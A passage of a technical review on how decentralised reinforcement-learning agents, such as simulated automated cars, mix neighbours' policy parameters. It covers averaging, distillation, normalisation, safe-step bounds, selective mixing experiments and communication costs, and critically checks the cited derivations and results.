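| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,244 | 1,853 | 2,810 | 2,751 |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | −5.38 | −8.03 | −5.05 | −5.95 |

On all four tasks, the plain average was a worse starting point than random weights, and the aligned average was the best. The result for the walker is fairly clear, but on the two arm tasks the differences are small compared with the variation between test episodes. The test also compares merged policies only after retraining, so it does not measure the barrier. Nobody seems to have measured the barrier directly yet for policies trained by reinforcement learning on the same task from different random weights.

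Some evolutionary methods provide related evidence. They create a new policy by copying some weights from one parent and some from another. Like averaging, this splicing depends on the order of the units. Bodnar, Day and Lió (2019), in *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, tested ten pairs of parents on Ant, a four-legged robot. The spliced policies regularly scored less than 40% of the better parent's return. Gangwani and Peng (2017), in *Policy Optimization by Genetic Distillation*, also found very low returns after splicing in eight tests on HalfCheetah.

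Both groups got much better results with distillation, which trains a network to imitate the parents' actions. Bodnar and colleagues' distilled policies generally did at least as well as the parents. Distillation matches behaviour rather than weights, so the order of the units doesn't matter and the networks can have different shapes.

Distillation can still fail at the obstacle if the new network imitates both drivers at once, because the average of left and right is straight ahead. Bodnar and colleagues avoid this by imitating only the parent whose action has the higher Q-value in each state. Gangwani and Peng first train a small network to decide which parent to follow in each state, then distil the resulting mixture. This took about 5,000 steps of experience from the mixture and up to 5,000 more from the new policy, compared with the million steps for which each policy trained in the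 study.

Policies that share a long training history are easier to average. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of one language model in simulated apps, one on easier tasks and the other on harder ones. The merged model completed as many tasks as a model trained on both sets together. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), three specialists trained from the same base model had average coding scores of 50.9, 46.1 and 44.4. A simple merge of all three scored 48.5, and the base model scored 41.1. But these models had learned most of their abilities before they separated, while the cars in the traffic study learn to drive from scratch.

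### Choosing between averaging, aligning and distilling

An agent can check for both kinds of failure without taking any environment steps. It runs its own network, the received network and their average on a few hundred stored observations, then compares the actions. If the first two agree but the average chooses different actions, the networks' units probably do not match, and aligning them may help. If the first two disagree, they have learned different behaviour. The agent then needs to find out which is better in those states, and can imitate that one or keep its own. If all three agree, the average is probably safe, at least in situations like the stored ones.

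The simplest approach for a new system is to give all agents the same initial parameters and start mixing before their policies diverge. An agent that joins later can copy all of a neighbour's parameters, which also gives it the group's order of units. If it has already learned something worth keeping, it can instead align its network with the neighbour's or distil its policy into a copy of the neighbour's network. The consensus distance is a useful warning sign within such a group, but not between agents that started with different parameters, because two networks with identical behaviour can have very different weights.

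### Normalisation, optimiser state and critics

Even if the policy networks are compatible, other parts of the agents may not be. Many agents normalise their observations by subtracting a running mean μ and dividing by a running standard deviation σ. Suppose one car has recorded speeds with μ = 20 and σ = 5 metres per second, and another with μ = 10 and σ = 2. A speed of 15 then enters the first car's network as −1 and the second's as +2.5, so the cars would react differently to the same speed even with identical weights.

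If neighbours send μ and σ with their parameters, the receiver can correct for this exactly. It multiplies each first-layer weight w in the neighbour's network by σ_own/σ_neighbour and adds w(μ_own − μ_neighbour)/σ_neighbour to the bias of the unit that weight feeds. The neighbour's network then gives the same outputs as before, but takes the receiver's normalised observations as input.

When the agents' environments differ, keeping the statistics private may be better. Pang, Ni and Zhong (2025) tested this in *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity*, using three PPO agents whose simulated robots had limbs of different lengths. A server averaged their policies and critics, while each agent kept its own μ and σ. The table gives the best returns, averaged over the three agents and five seeds.

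| Task | Learning alone | Averaging | Averaging with private normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,923 | 2,239 | 3,938 |
| Ant | 2,168 | 3,370 | 4,354 |
| Walker2d | 2,304 | 2,931 | 3,532 |

Only the last group normalised its observations, so some of its advantage may come from normalisation rather than averaging. Normalisation could also have helped agents that learn alone.

Pang and colleagues also tried shared statistics on HalfCheetah, and training became unstable. However, their server averaged the agents' variances without adding the spread between their means. For the two cars, with equal amounts of data, this gives a variance of 14.5, whereas the variance of their pooled speeds is 39.5. Correctly pooled statistics might work better.

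The optimiser also keeps information from before mixing. Adam, a widely used optimiser, stores running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. With the usual settings, a tenth of the old gradient average remains 22 updates after mixing, so it continues to push the policy in a direction calculated for the old parameters. If both averages are cleared, Adam's first update moves every weight by the full step size, however small its gradient. Averaging them across agents makes each message three times as long. There is little evidence on which option is best for policies, so a short trial comparing them is worthwhile. An agent that reorders its units must reorder Adam's averages in the same way.

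The critic causes a different problem because it was fitted to the old policy. Suppose a car's old policy always braked in time for the crossing, so its critic values a fast approach at 10. If the mixed policy brakes too late, the true value might be 4. Many algorithms estimate an action's advantage as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Until the critic adjusts, this estimate will favour actions that lead to a fast approach.

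Averaging the critics as well does not solve this. Pang and colleagues average both critics and policies to keep them consistent, but did not compare this with averaging policies alone. If two drivers pass an obstacle safely on opposite sides, each critic correctly predicts a high return for its own policy. The averaged critic also predicts a high return, but the averaged policy crashes. It is safer to keep the mixed policy fixed for a few batches while the critic learns from that policy's experience. Those batches count towards the agent's environment steps when its progress is compared with that of an agent learning alone.

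## Deciding how far to move towards a neighbour's policy

An agent whose network is compatible with its neighbours' still has to choose a mixing weight. An equal average gives a poor policy as much weight as a good one. In the traffic study, Yu and colleagues let each car test a reference policy before mixing. The car discards the policy if it seems to offer no gain. Otherwise, it calculates an upper limit for the mixing weight, ζ, and uses a value just below it.

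The group first published this test for PPO and then published a more general form for soft actor-critic. Both build on a 2002 result about how far an agent can change its policy without risking a lower return.

### Policy advantage

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduces conservative policy iteration, which is designed to improve a policy safely with an imperfect critic. The agent moves to a mixture, π_mix, which at every step follows the new policy π̃ with a small probability β and the old policy π otherwise. Switching entirely to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state, is riskier. If the critic's estimates are wrong by up to e, that switch can lower the return by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), or 198e for γ = 0.99.

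In Kakade and Langford's method, π̃ is an approximately greedy policy that the agent computes itself. Yu and colleagues replace it with a reference policy that each car assembles from pieces of several neighbours' parameters.

Moving towards π̃ is worthwhile if π̃ has a positive policy advantage. To calculate this, take the states that the agent visits under its own policy. In each one, average the advantage A(s, a) over the actions that π̃ would choose, and call the result a(s). The policy advantage, written A without brackets, is the expected discounted sum of these values over a run:

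A = E[a(s₀) + γa(s₁) + γ²a(s₂) + …]

Suppose a car spends 90% of its time on open road and 10% near a crossing. Compared with the car's own actions, a neighbour's actions are worth 0.2 less on the open road but 3 more near the crossing, an average gain of 0.12 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 100 times as large, so A = 12. The neighbour's policy is therefore worth moving towards, even though it is worse most of the time. The car can calculate this from its own critic and recorded states, without driving under the neighbour's policy.

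The calculation covers only states that the agent already visits, so it can undervalue a neighbour's better policy. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that chooses at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps to get there. If a neighbour has learned to walk straight to the goal but the agent has never reached the reward, the agent's critic will estimate the advantage of the neighbour's policy at about zero. Comparing the two policies' measured returns would immediately show which is better.

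### The size of a safe step

The gain from a new policy equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along a run of the new one:

J(π_mix) − J(π) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

In every state, the agent's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so the mixture's actions have an average advantage of βa(s). If the mixture led to the same states as the old policy, the gain would be exactly βA.

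However, π̃'s actions may lead elsewhere. The probability that the agent has not yet used π̃ by step t is (1 − β)ᵗ, and in that case its state has the same distribution as before. Otherwise it may be in the worst possible state for π̃. Let ε be the largest size of a(s), positive or negative, in any state. Being in the wrong state then costs at most 2εβ at that step. Multiplying by the probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵗ and summing over the run gives a total loss of at most

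2εγβ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − β)))

Yu and colleagues simplify this by replacing the second factor in the denominator with the smaller number 1 − γ. The bound becomes

J(π_mix) − J(π) ≥ βA − Cβ², where C = 2εγ/(1 − γ)²

The right-hand side is positive if A is positive and β is below A/C. It reaches its highest value, A²/(4C), halfway to that limit.

In the crossing example, ε is 3, so C is 59,400 and A/C is 0.0002. The car could safely follow its neighbour's policy about once in 5,000 steps, and the guaranteed gain would be at most 0.0006.

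No reference policy does much better. Since A is a discounted sum of terms no larger than ε, it cannot exceed ε/(1 − γ), and therefore

A/C ≤ (1 − γ)/(2γ)

For γ = 0.99, the guarantee covers a weight of at most about 0.5% on the neighbours' policies, whereas an equal average with four neighbours gives them a combined weight of 80%. The limit is higher for agents that look less far ahead. It is 5.6% for γ = 0.9, the value Yu and colleagues used in the PPO version.

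A sharper proof would barely change the limit. Without the simplification, the bound at most doubles the limit, to 1% for γ = 0.99, and Kakade and Langford note that this bound is exact in a two-state example. One such example is a road with two lanes. A car starts in the left lane, and its own policy is to stay in its current lane, which earns 0 per step. The neighbour's policy moves to the right lane, earning 1, but then loses 1 at every further step. The car never visits the right lane under its own policy, so the policy advantage omits these losses and comes to 100, the highest possible for ε = 1. Following the neighbour's policy 0.5% of the time raises the car's return by 0.17. At 1% the gain is almost zero, and at 80% the return falls by 78.

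Moving towards most neighbours' policies is less risky than this. As *Safe Policy Iteration* explains, one policy's action values give a good estimate of another's performance if the two lead to similar states. Cars that have mixed their parameters regularly probably visit similar states, so a larger step may often be harmless. The bound can't be used to confirm this, because it covers the worst case.

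### Counting randomness as a gain

The second version of the test has to include soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions. The return J now contains an extra αH at every step, where the entropy H measures how random the policy is in that state and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Yu and colleagues redefine the mean advantage accordingly:

a(s) = E[Q(s, ã)] − E[Q(s, a)] + α(H(π̃) − H(π))

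Here ã is an action drawn from π̃ and a is one drawn from π. A mixture of two different policies is also more random than the two are on average, which adds another positive term to the bound. Yu and colleagues drop this term and get the same two conditions as before. When α = 0, the bound reduces to the ordinary one.

A reference policy can therefore pass by being more random. Suppose α = 0.1 and π̃ draws its accelerations from a Gaussian with twice the standard deviation of the car's own. Ignoring the limits on acceleration, its entropy is higher by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which adds 0.07 per step to its entropy bonus. It then passes even if its actions are worth up to 0.07 less. The bound guarantees a rise only in the return that includes this bonus, so traffic may still get slower. Each car also adjusts α during training, so two cars may evaluate the same policy differently.

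### From action probabilities to network weights

The bound applies to an agent that mixes action probabilities, but the cars mix weights. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extends Kakade and Langford's bound to any new policy, including one made by mixing weights. It replaces β with the largest change in the agent's behaviour in any state, defined as half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. The square of this change is never more than the KL divergence, the expected value of log(π(a|s)/π_mix(a|s)) over actions drawn from π. The constant increases to 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest advantage of any single action. Bounds of this type are still a standard starting point. For example, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses one for agents built on language models.

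Yu and colleagues set β equal to the square root of the largest KL divergence in any state, while keeping the smaller constant C. They then estimate the divergence from the weights. With Δ = θ̃ − θ, a small mixing step gives

KL ≈ ½ζ²ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Substituting this into β < A/C leads to

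ζ < (A/C) · √(2/(ΔᵀFΔ))

Neither paper states this formula. Both have the same square root on the right-hand side, but the soft actor-critic paper multiplies it by (A/C)^½ and the PPO paper by (A/C)^¼. Because A/C is small, this difference in exponent greatly changes the limit. The table gives the limits for A/C = 0.005 and a reference policy whose KL divergence from the car's own policy is 0.02.

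| Version | Power of A/C | Condition on the KL divergence | Upper limit for ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the stated steps | 1 | KL < (A/C)² | 0.035 |
| Printed for soft actor-critic | 1/2 | KL < A/C | 0.50 |
| Printed for PPO | 1/4 | KL < √(A/C) | None (1.88) |

The proof in the soft actor-critic paper states the condition as √KL < A/C, from which the first power follows, so the printed theorem does not match its proof. The PPO paper gives no proof and takes its theorem from *Trustable Policy Collaboration Scheme for Multi-Agent Stigmergic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022).

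A later bound offers a separate check. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced the largest change in any state with the average change over the states that the agent visits. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) expresses this in terms of the average KL divergence:

J(π_mix) − J(π) ≥ A_mix − (2γε_mix/(1 − γ)²) · √(KL/2)

A_mix and ε_mix are the policy advantage and the largest mean advantage of the mixed policy. If mixing with weight ζ gives the car ζ times the reference policy's mean advantage in every state, the condition for a gain works out as

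ζ < (A/C) · 2/√(ΔᵀFΔ)

This is 1.4 times the limit derived above, with the same power of A/C, so the first power is correct. The proof requires the largest divergence in any state, but the Fisher matrix gives only an average. The check also shows that the average is enough under the same condition on mean advantages.

With the first power, the guarantee covers only very small changes in behaviour. For γ = 0.99, the KL divergence between the old and the mixed policy has to stay below about 0.000025. Programs that use trust regions commonly limit the average KL divergence of each update to about 0.01, which is 400 times as much. Schulman and colleagues chose such a fixed limit because following their theory would make the steps very small.

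### Where the traffic system departs from the proof

Even the corrected formula assumes that mixing weights has the same effect as mixing action probabilities. In the earlier example, one policy passes an obstacle a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. If the neighbour's side is slightly faster, its policy has a positive advantage, but mixing the output layers with ζ = 0.1 only brings the car 20 centimetres closer to the obstacle. The car adopts this mixed policy even though only the neighbour's policy has met the test. The car could avoid this by calculating the advantage of the mixed policy instead, which takes only one more pass through the network per stored observation.

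The proof also assumes the critic's values are exact. Achiam derives a second bound for estimated advantages that may be wrong by up to c. If the mixed policies rarely choose the same actions, the estimated a(s) must then average more than 2c before any step is safe. A smaller β does not help, because it shrinks the estimated gain and the possible error together. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) object to cautious policy updates in general because the guarantees need accurate values for every state and action. They add that the guarantee behind soft actor-critic holds only in the tabular setting. Their method trains a critic whose estimates, in theory, never exceed the true return, so an agent's performance cannot fall below the estimate even if its policy gets worse. Such a critic could suit mixing, but they tested it only with single agents on simple control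 tasks.

Sampling adds further error. In the soft actor-critic version, each car estimates A from 50 stored steps. For each one, it divides the difference between the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action by the probability with which the car originally chose it, then multiplies the result by Q. With a reward of about 0.66 per step, Q is around 66. If the probability ratios vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 50 samples has an error of about

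0.5 × 66/√50 ≈ 4.7

The neighbour who was better near the crossing had a true average of 0.12 per step, and with this much noise the test would accept its policy 51% of the time. Subtracting V(s) from Q would not change the expected result, because the differences in probability add up to zero in every state, but it would reduce the error to about 0.07 if the advantages of single actions are typically about 1. The PPO version already multiplies by an estimated advantage, and it uses 200 samples.

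The soft actor-critic cars also draw these samples from a memory of 100,000 steps, or at least 66 full episodes on the figure-eight road, but the formula requires the states that the car visits now.

Two more details affect the size of ζ, in opposite directions. A is defined as a discounted sum over a whole run, but the estimators in both papers average per step. Unless the program multiplies that average by 1/(1 − γ), A is 100 times too small for γ = 0.99, which makes the limit printed for soft actor-critic ten times lower. To save time, Yu and colleagues also approximate the Fisher matrix with the average gradient of a batch. If this means averaging the gradients before multiplying them, ΔᵀFΔ is about 50 times too small with 50 samples, because gradients of log π for actions drawn from the current policy average out to zero. The limit on ζ is then seven times too high.

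This shortcut is unnecessary because the formula uses only the single number ΔᵀFΔ, not the full matrix, which has 4.6 billion entries for a policy with 68,000 parameters. That number equals the average of (Δ · ∇ log π)², which takes one gradient and one dot product per sample. An agent can also skip the approximation and calculate the KL divergence between its old and mixed policies directly. If both policies are Gaussian, an exact formula gives the divergence from their means and covariances.

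Finally, the analysis does not account for other cars that may mix in the same round, so the two cars at the crossing could each pass the test and still both end up yielding. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this problem for ordinary learning updates by having agents update one after another, but the traffic system has no such order. According to *Off-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the 2021 method also makes poor use of experience in difficult scenarios.

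### Selective mixing in simulated traffic

Since the guarantee does not cover the system as built, the evidence for selective mixing is experimental. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments in Flow, a simulator for roads that automated cars share with human drivers. One scenario was the figure-eight road with nine learning cars, and the other was Merge, a motorway with a slip road. In Merge, up to 2,200 vehicles an hour arrive on the motorway and 100 on the slip road. Thirteen of the vehicles in each episode are learning cars, which can exchange parameters within 400 metres. The reward is again the normalised average speed of all vehicles.

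Each method ran five times. The table's Merge results are averages over the last five tests of training. The results for the figure-eight road come from the earlier PPO paper and cover several settings of each method.

| Scenario and algorithm | Plain averaging | Selective mixing | Reference policies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, soft actor-critic | 0.482 ± 0.016 | 0.661 ± 0.017 | 45% |
| Merge, PPO | 0.535 ± 0.003 | 0.653 ± 0.020 | 46% |
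| Figure eight, PPO | 0.193–0.199 | 0.208–0.214 | 37–43% |

In Merge, selective mixing raised the average reward by 37% with soft actor-critic and by 22% with PPO. These gains are many times larger than the variation between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. On the figure-eight road, the gain with PPO was only about 5 to 10%. Soft actor-critic learned somewhat faster and more steadily there with selective mixing than with plain averaging. Cars that learned alone were less stable than cars that used either kind of mixing.

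It is less clear why selective mixing did better. Unlike in plain averaging, the cars reject some reference policies and limit how far they move towards the rest, and either change could account for the gain. Yu and colleagues do not report the weights the cars used, and they did not try plain averaging with a small fixed ζ. If that had done as well, the cars would not need the test.

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the test responds to more than noise, because a test that responded only to noise would still accept about half of all reference policies. There is some evidence that it does. On the figure-eight road, Yu and colleagues counted how often each car received parameters from each other car and how often it accepted the result. Acceptances were uneven and asymmetrical between pairs of cars, which pure noise would be unlikely to produce over thousands of exchanges. A direct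 check would be to let cars accept reference policies at random, at the same rate and with the same weights, and compare the rewards.

Plain averaging probably did so badly in Merge more because of the size of its steps than because the cars have different roles. If all 12 other learning cars are in range, an equal average has ζ = 0.92. Cars on the slip road do have to behave differently from those on the motorway, but they make up only about one vehicle in 23, so the 13 learning cars in an episode will often include none from the slip road.

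The results support selective mixing as a heuristic for this kind of traffic, and the improvement under two learning algorithms makes it more credible. But all the evidence comes from one research group and one simulator, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments or tried the test on other tasks.

### Setting the weight in practice

An agent can keep the idea of the test without relying on its formula. It first chooses a limit δ for the average KL divergence between its old and mixed policies, as in a trust region. For small steps, the largest weight within this limit is

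ζ = √(δ/KL_full)

where KL_full is the divergence between the agent's policy and the reference policy, estimated as ½ΔᵀFΔ. With δ = 0.01, an agent can adopt a reference policy in full if KL_full is 0.01 or less, but moves only 7% of the way if it is 2. This corrects a weakness of the equal average, which uses the same ζ for a neighbour that behaves almost identically and for one that behaves very differently. The agent should then calculate the actual divergence of the mixed policy on stored observations, and halve ζ until it is within the limit.

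Next, the agent estimates the policy advantage of the mixed policy, subtracting V(s) to reduce noise. Requiring only a positive estimate is a weak test, because half of the policies with zero true advantage would pass. Requiring the estimate to exceed twice its standard error reduces this to about 2%, but the stricter test also rejects more useful policies, particularly when there are few samples. Increasing the number of samples from 50 to 5,000 cuts the standard error by a factor of ten if the samples are independent. The extra computation is modest for networks of this size, but the samples should come from recent driving.

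A limit of 0.01 provides no useful guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that an update within the limit δ lowers the return by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)² if its policy advantage is not negative. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,400ε. Even with ε = 0.1 the bound is 140, which is more than the highest possible return of 100 when rewards are at most 1 per step. The support for such limits comes from experiments, in which Schulman and colleagues found that updates of this size tended to improve the policy steadily on simulated robots and Atari games.

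Experience with trust-region methods carries over only partly to mixing. A trust-region algorithm searches within its limit for the change with the highest estimated gain, whereas a mixing agent can only move towards the policy it has received. A small step in a useless direction does little harm and little good. The value of a mixing round therefore depends mostly on the reference policy, and when that policy is poor, choosing ζ carefully can only limit the damage.

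## Choosing what to send and how often

An agent builds its reference policy from what its neighbours send, and sending every parameter to every neighbour uses a lot of bandwidth. An agent can reduce this by fetching a different piece of the policy from each of several neighbours and joining the pieces. Agents can also exchange only part of their networks so that they can behave differently, with the group averaging most of the network while each agent keeps some layers to itself.

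### The cost of a mixing round

Suppose N agents each receive the equivalent of κ complete policies per round, and a policy has d parameters stored as 32-bit numbers. The group then sends

N × d × 32 × κ bits

The message volumes that Yu and colleagues report for soft actor-critic fit a network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs. Such a network has 68,098 parameters and takes up 272 kilobytes. In the Merge scenario, 13 learning cars each receive up to three policies, so the total is up to 10.6 megabytes per round. If every car received the policies of all 12 others, the total would be 42.5 megabytes.

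With a round every eight seconds of driving, each car receives about 0.8 megabits per second. Yu and colleagues assume a vehicle message format that carries 4,480 bytes per message, so one policy takes about 61 messages.

### Building a policy from segments

Suppose car A has five neighbours, B to F, and the number of segments P is 4. One reference policy then takes five steps:

1. Car A divides its parameter vector into four equal segments of about 17,000 numbers.
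2. It picks a different random neighbour for each segment, say D, B, F and C, and asks each one for that segment.
3. Each of these neighbours cuts its own policy in the same way and returns the requested segment, which takes up about 68 kilobytes.
4. Car A joins the four segments, in order, into a complete reference policy.
5. It applies the acceptance test and, if the policy passes, moves its own parameters towards it.

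Yu and colleagues call each policy built this way a replica. With κ = 3, car A goes through steps 2 to 5 three times, with new random neighbours each time. It mixes in the replicas one after another, so their effects add up. If it accepts all three with a mixing weight of 0.1, its own parameters keep a weight of 0.9³, or about 73%. If a car has fewer neighbours than P or κ, it lowers that value to the number of neighbours it has.

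The formula for data traffic does not contain P, because four quarters from four neighbours are as much data as one whole policy from one neighbour. Fetching segments saves data only compared with fetching all four neighbours' complete policies, but it does spread the load across links. At one megabit per second per link, a whole policy takes 2.2 seconds to arrive from one neighbour, but only about half a second if four neighbours send a quarter each at the same time. Each replica also combines recent learning from four neighbours instead of one.

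### Why a stitched network can work

A segment is trained together with the rest of its own network, so it may not work with segments from another. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. One neighbour has the weights (2, 0.5) and another has (0.5, 2), so both output x. An agent that takes one weight from each will output either 4x or 0.25x. Averaging the weights gives about 1.56x, which is still wrong but closer to x.

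If the first neighbour has parameters (1.1, 0.91) and the second has (0.91, 1.1), each neighbour's two deviations cancel out in its own network. Averaging largely preserves this and gives 1.01x, but stitching separates the deviations and gives about 1.21x or 0.83x. Stitching therefore needs the networks to be closer together than averaging does.

The cuts can also split a layer's parameters among several cars. Nearly all of the traffic network's parameters are in the matrix between its two hidden layers. If the program lists parameters layer by layer and unit by unit, as is common, all three cuts fall inside that matrix. Car A's reference policy then has D's first hidden layer, but about three quarters of its second-layer units come from B, F and C, where they were trained on the outputs of those cars' own first layers. Cutting between layers would avoid splitting the matrix but make the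 segments very unequal in size.

A stitched policy can work if the agents have the same architecture, list their parameters in the same order, and have matching hidden units and similar weights. Agents that start from common parameters and mix regularly can meet these conditions. If an agent picks the neighbour for each segment uniformly at random, the segment it receives is on average the mean of the neighbours' segments. Repeated small steps towards stitched policies then behave like steps towards the neighbours' mean, with added noise. A single stitched policy is as far from that mean, in root mean square, as a randomly chosen neighbour's policy.

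The acceptance test can filter out bad combinations, but its estimates are noisy, which limits its reliability. In the PPO version, Yu and colleagues built the plain-averaging baseline from stitched replicas, so some of the baseline's poor performance may come from the stitching rather than the averaging.

### Segments, replicas and intervals in simulated traffic

The table gives Yu and colleagues' results for soft actor-critic with selective mixing in Merge, and shows the spread of each reward over five runs. The interval is the number of policy updates between rounds.

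| Segments | Replicas | Interval | Average reward | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.654 ± 0.025 | 7.6 GB |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.621 ± 0.079 | 7.5 GB |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.661 ± 0.017 | 7.7 GB |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 0.651 ± 0.028 | 7.6 GB |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.654 ± 0.025 | 2.6 GB |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 0.664 ± 0.012 | 10.5 GB |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.657 ± 0.016 | 9.7 GB |
| 4 | 3 (inferred) | 72 | 0.671 ± 0.028 | 0.60 GB |
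| 4 | 3 (inferred) | 144 | 0.658 ± 0.027 | 0.31 GB |

The number of replicas in the last two rows is inferred from the number of reference policies built. At interval 72 the cars exchange policies a ninth as often as at interval 8, so they should build about 1,140 reference policies with one replica per round, or 3,390 with three. They built 2,351. Three replicas is more likely, because a shortage of neighbours could explain a number below 3,390, while a number twice the expected 1,140 is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues describe the data volumes as totals per epoch, but an epoch has time for only about ten rounds, or 0.1 GB, so the totals must cover a large part of training.

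The best average reward came at interval 72, which sent a thirteenth as much data as interval 8. Settings that sent much less data performed about as well, within the precision of the experiment, but this does not show that less frequent mixing is better. The difference in reward is 0.010, and its standard error is about 0.015 if the reported spreads are standard deviations. With this much variation, reliably detecting a real difference of 0.010 would take more than 40 runs per setting.

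None of the other differences is clear either. The low average for two segments could be due to a single bad run, since four runs at 0.66 and one at 0.46 would give almost exactly the reported mean and spread. The comparison of five and seven replicas is also weak, because the cars built fewer policies in total with seven than with five. This was probably because they seldom had more than about four neighbours in range. The same shortage of neighbours would often have reduced six segments to four or fewer.

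Cars accepted 40% of whole policies and 45 to 49% of policies stitched together from segments. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to useful randomness from combining segments. However, under soft actor-critic's acceptance test, a policy can score higher by acting more randomly, so a higher acceptance rate does not mean that the policies were better. The rewards did not clearly improve.

In the PPO version on the figure-eight road, Yu and colleagues found that the final reward rose as P went from 2 to 5 and fell at 6 and 7. They attribute the drop to a loss of coherence when a policy is made of too many pieces. This is plausible given how stitching works, but the same rise and fall did not appear clearly in Merge.

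#### Slower learning at long intervals

Final rewards don't show how long the cars took to learn. In the soft actor-critic experiments, Yu and colleagues found that longer intervals made learning slower and much less stable. For PPO, they count the reference policies built before the reward curve levelled off, which allows a rough estimate of the delay. Dividing that count by the number of cars and the number of replicas gives the number of rounds, and multiplying by the interval gives the amount of driving.

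When the cars held a communication round after every batch of 250 steps, they needed about 1,270 batches. When they held one after every 5, 10 or 15 batches, they needed 1,800 to 1,980 batches, which is at least 40% more driving. The paper's data volumes for these longer intervals are twice what its policy counts imply. If the volumes are right, the cars needed about three times as much driving. At the longest interval, they sent between a tenth and a fifth as much data, and the final reward fell only from 0.212 to 0.210.

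Tan's hunters showed the same pattern, learning faster with averaging but gaining no lasting advantage. Whether a long interval is worthwhile therefore depends on whether driving or bandwidth is scarcer.

Extra replicas did little to speed up learning. By the same calculation, the PPO cars needed about 1,450 rounds with one replica, 1,270 with two, 1,510 with four and 1,150 with eight. Eight replicas needed a fifth fewer rounds than one but more than six times the data. Learning was slowest with four replicas, although Yu and colleagues conclude that more replicas speed it up.

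There is little evidence on intervals from other tasks. Ren and colleagues, for example, tested only one interval.

### Fewer bits and fewer parameters

Agents can also shorten messages by quantisation, rounding each parameter to fewer bits. Using 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data, and 8 bits cuts it to a quarter. The rounding error has to be small compared with how much learning has changed the parameters since the agents last mixed, which can be a strict requirement.

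Suppose the weights in a layer lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With 8 bits, the 256 available values are 0.0008 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.0004. The soft actor-critic cars use a step size of 0.00004. An optimiser such as Adam moves a weight by roughly the step size at each update, so eight updates would change it by at most about 0.0003. Rounding could therefore hide most of what a neighbour learned since the last round. With 16 bits, the rounding error is at most about 0.0000015, which is negligible here.

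An agent can get more precision from 8 bits by sending the change in its weights since its last message, because changes cover a much smaller range than the weights themselves. The receiver needs the previous version to add the change to, and cars that keep meeting new neighbours often won't have it.

Sparse messages leave out some parameters. Yu and colleagues list several such methods from decentralised federated learning, including one that sends random subsets of the parameters and another that sends the layers with the largest squared gradients relative to their size. If the receiver keeps its own values for whatever is missing, agents can mix a quarter of a policy by sending a quarter of the data. The resulting network is still, in effect, stitched together from different policies, but most of its parameters are the receiver's own.

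The same rule would also work for lost messages. In a test on the figure-eight road, losing up to 20% of packets hardly affected the cars' performance. But real radio links may lose packets in long bursts, which can remove an entire segment at once.

### A shared trunk with private heads

Keeping some parameters private lets agents differ, but it also raises the question of which layers serve the same purpose in every agent. Wang and colleagues separate a shared trunk, which turns observations into features, from the private heads that use those features. They study this design in a theorem and an experiment, which both use a central server but differ in which parts of the agents are shared.

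In the theorem, the critic of agent k estimates the value of state s as

Vₖ(s) = φ(s)ᵀBωₖ

Here φ(s) is a fixed list of features, B is a matrix that reduces them to a smaller number of combinations, and ωₖ contains agent k's weights for those combinations. In every round, each agent updates its copy of B, and the server averages the copies. Each agent keeps ωₖ and its entire policy private, so the agents share only part of their critics. The proof assumes that the same few combinations can express every agent's values exactly. It also requires a simulator that can return the agent to a starting state at random moments.

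Under these assumptions, the agents' mean squared policy gradient falls as 1/√(TK) over T rounds with K agents, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues call this a linear speed-up, but it reduces the number of communication rounds rather than the experience each agent needs. To achieve it, each agent has to collect K² steps per round, or 36 steps for six agents, plus a second batch of the same size for its policy. If S = TK² is the number of steps an agent collects over all rounds, counting only one of the two batches, the rate becomes √(K/S). For a fixed amount of experience per agent, the bound therefore gets weaker as more agents join.

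The experiment shares much more. Its PPO agents have a trunk with two hidden layers of 256 units, which feeds both the policy and the critic. The server averages only this trunk, and each agent keeps its own final policy layer, final critic layer and exploration noise parameters. The theorem applies when the whole policy stays private, so it does not explain why averaging most of the policy should work.

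On Hopper with different action maps, averaging all parameters helped when there were two maps but harmed learning when there were six. With two maps, keeping the heads private gave 2.04 times the return of learning alone and 1.40 times the return of averaging everything. With six maps, the factors were 2.63 and 3.78.

This is close to an ideal case for private heads. A private final layer can undo an action map's reordering exactly by reordering its own rows, and it can partly compensate for the scale, so one trunk can serve all six agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that having six different maps also makes the trunk learn features that do not depend on the map. The larger gain with six maps is weak evidence for this, because the two settings use different scales, so even the agents learning alone faced different tasks in each.

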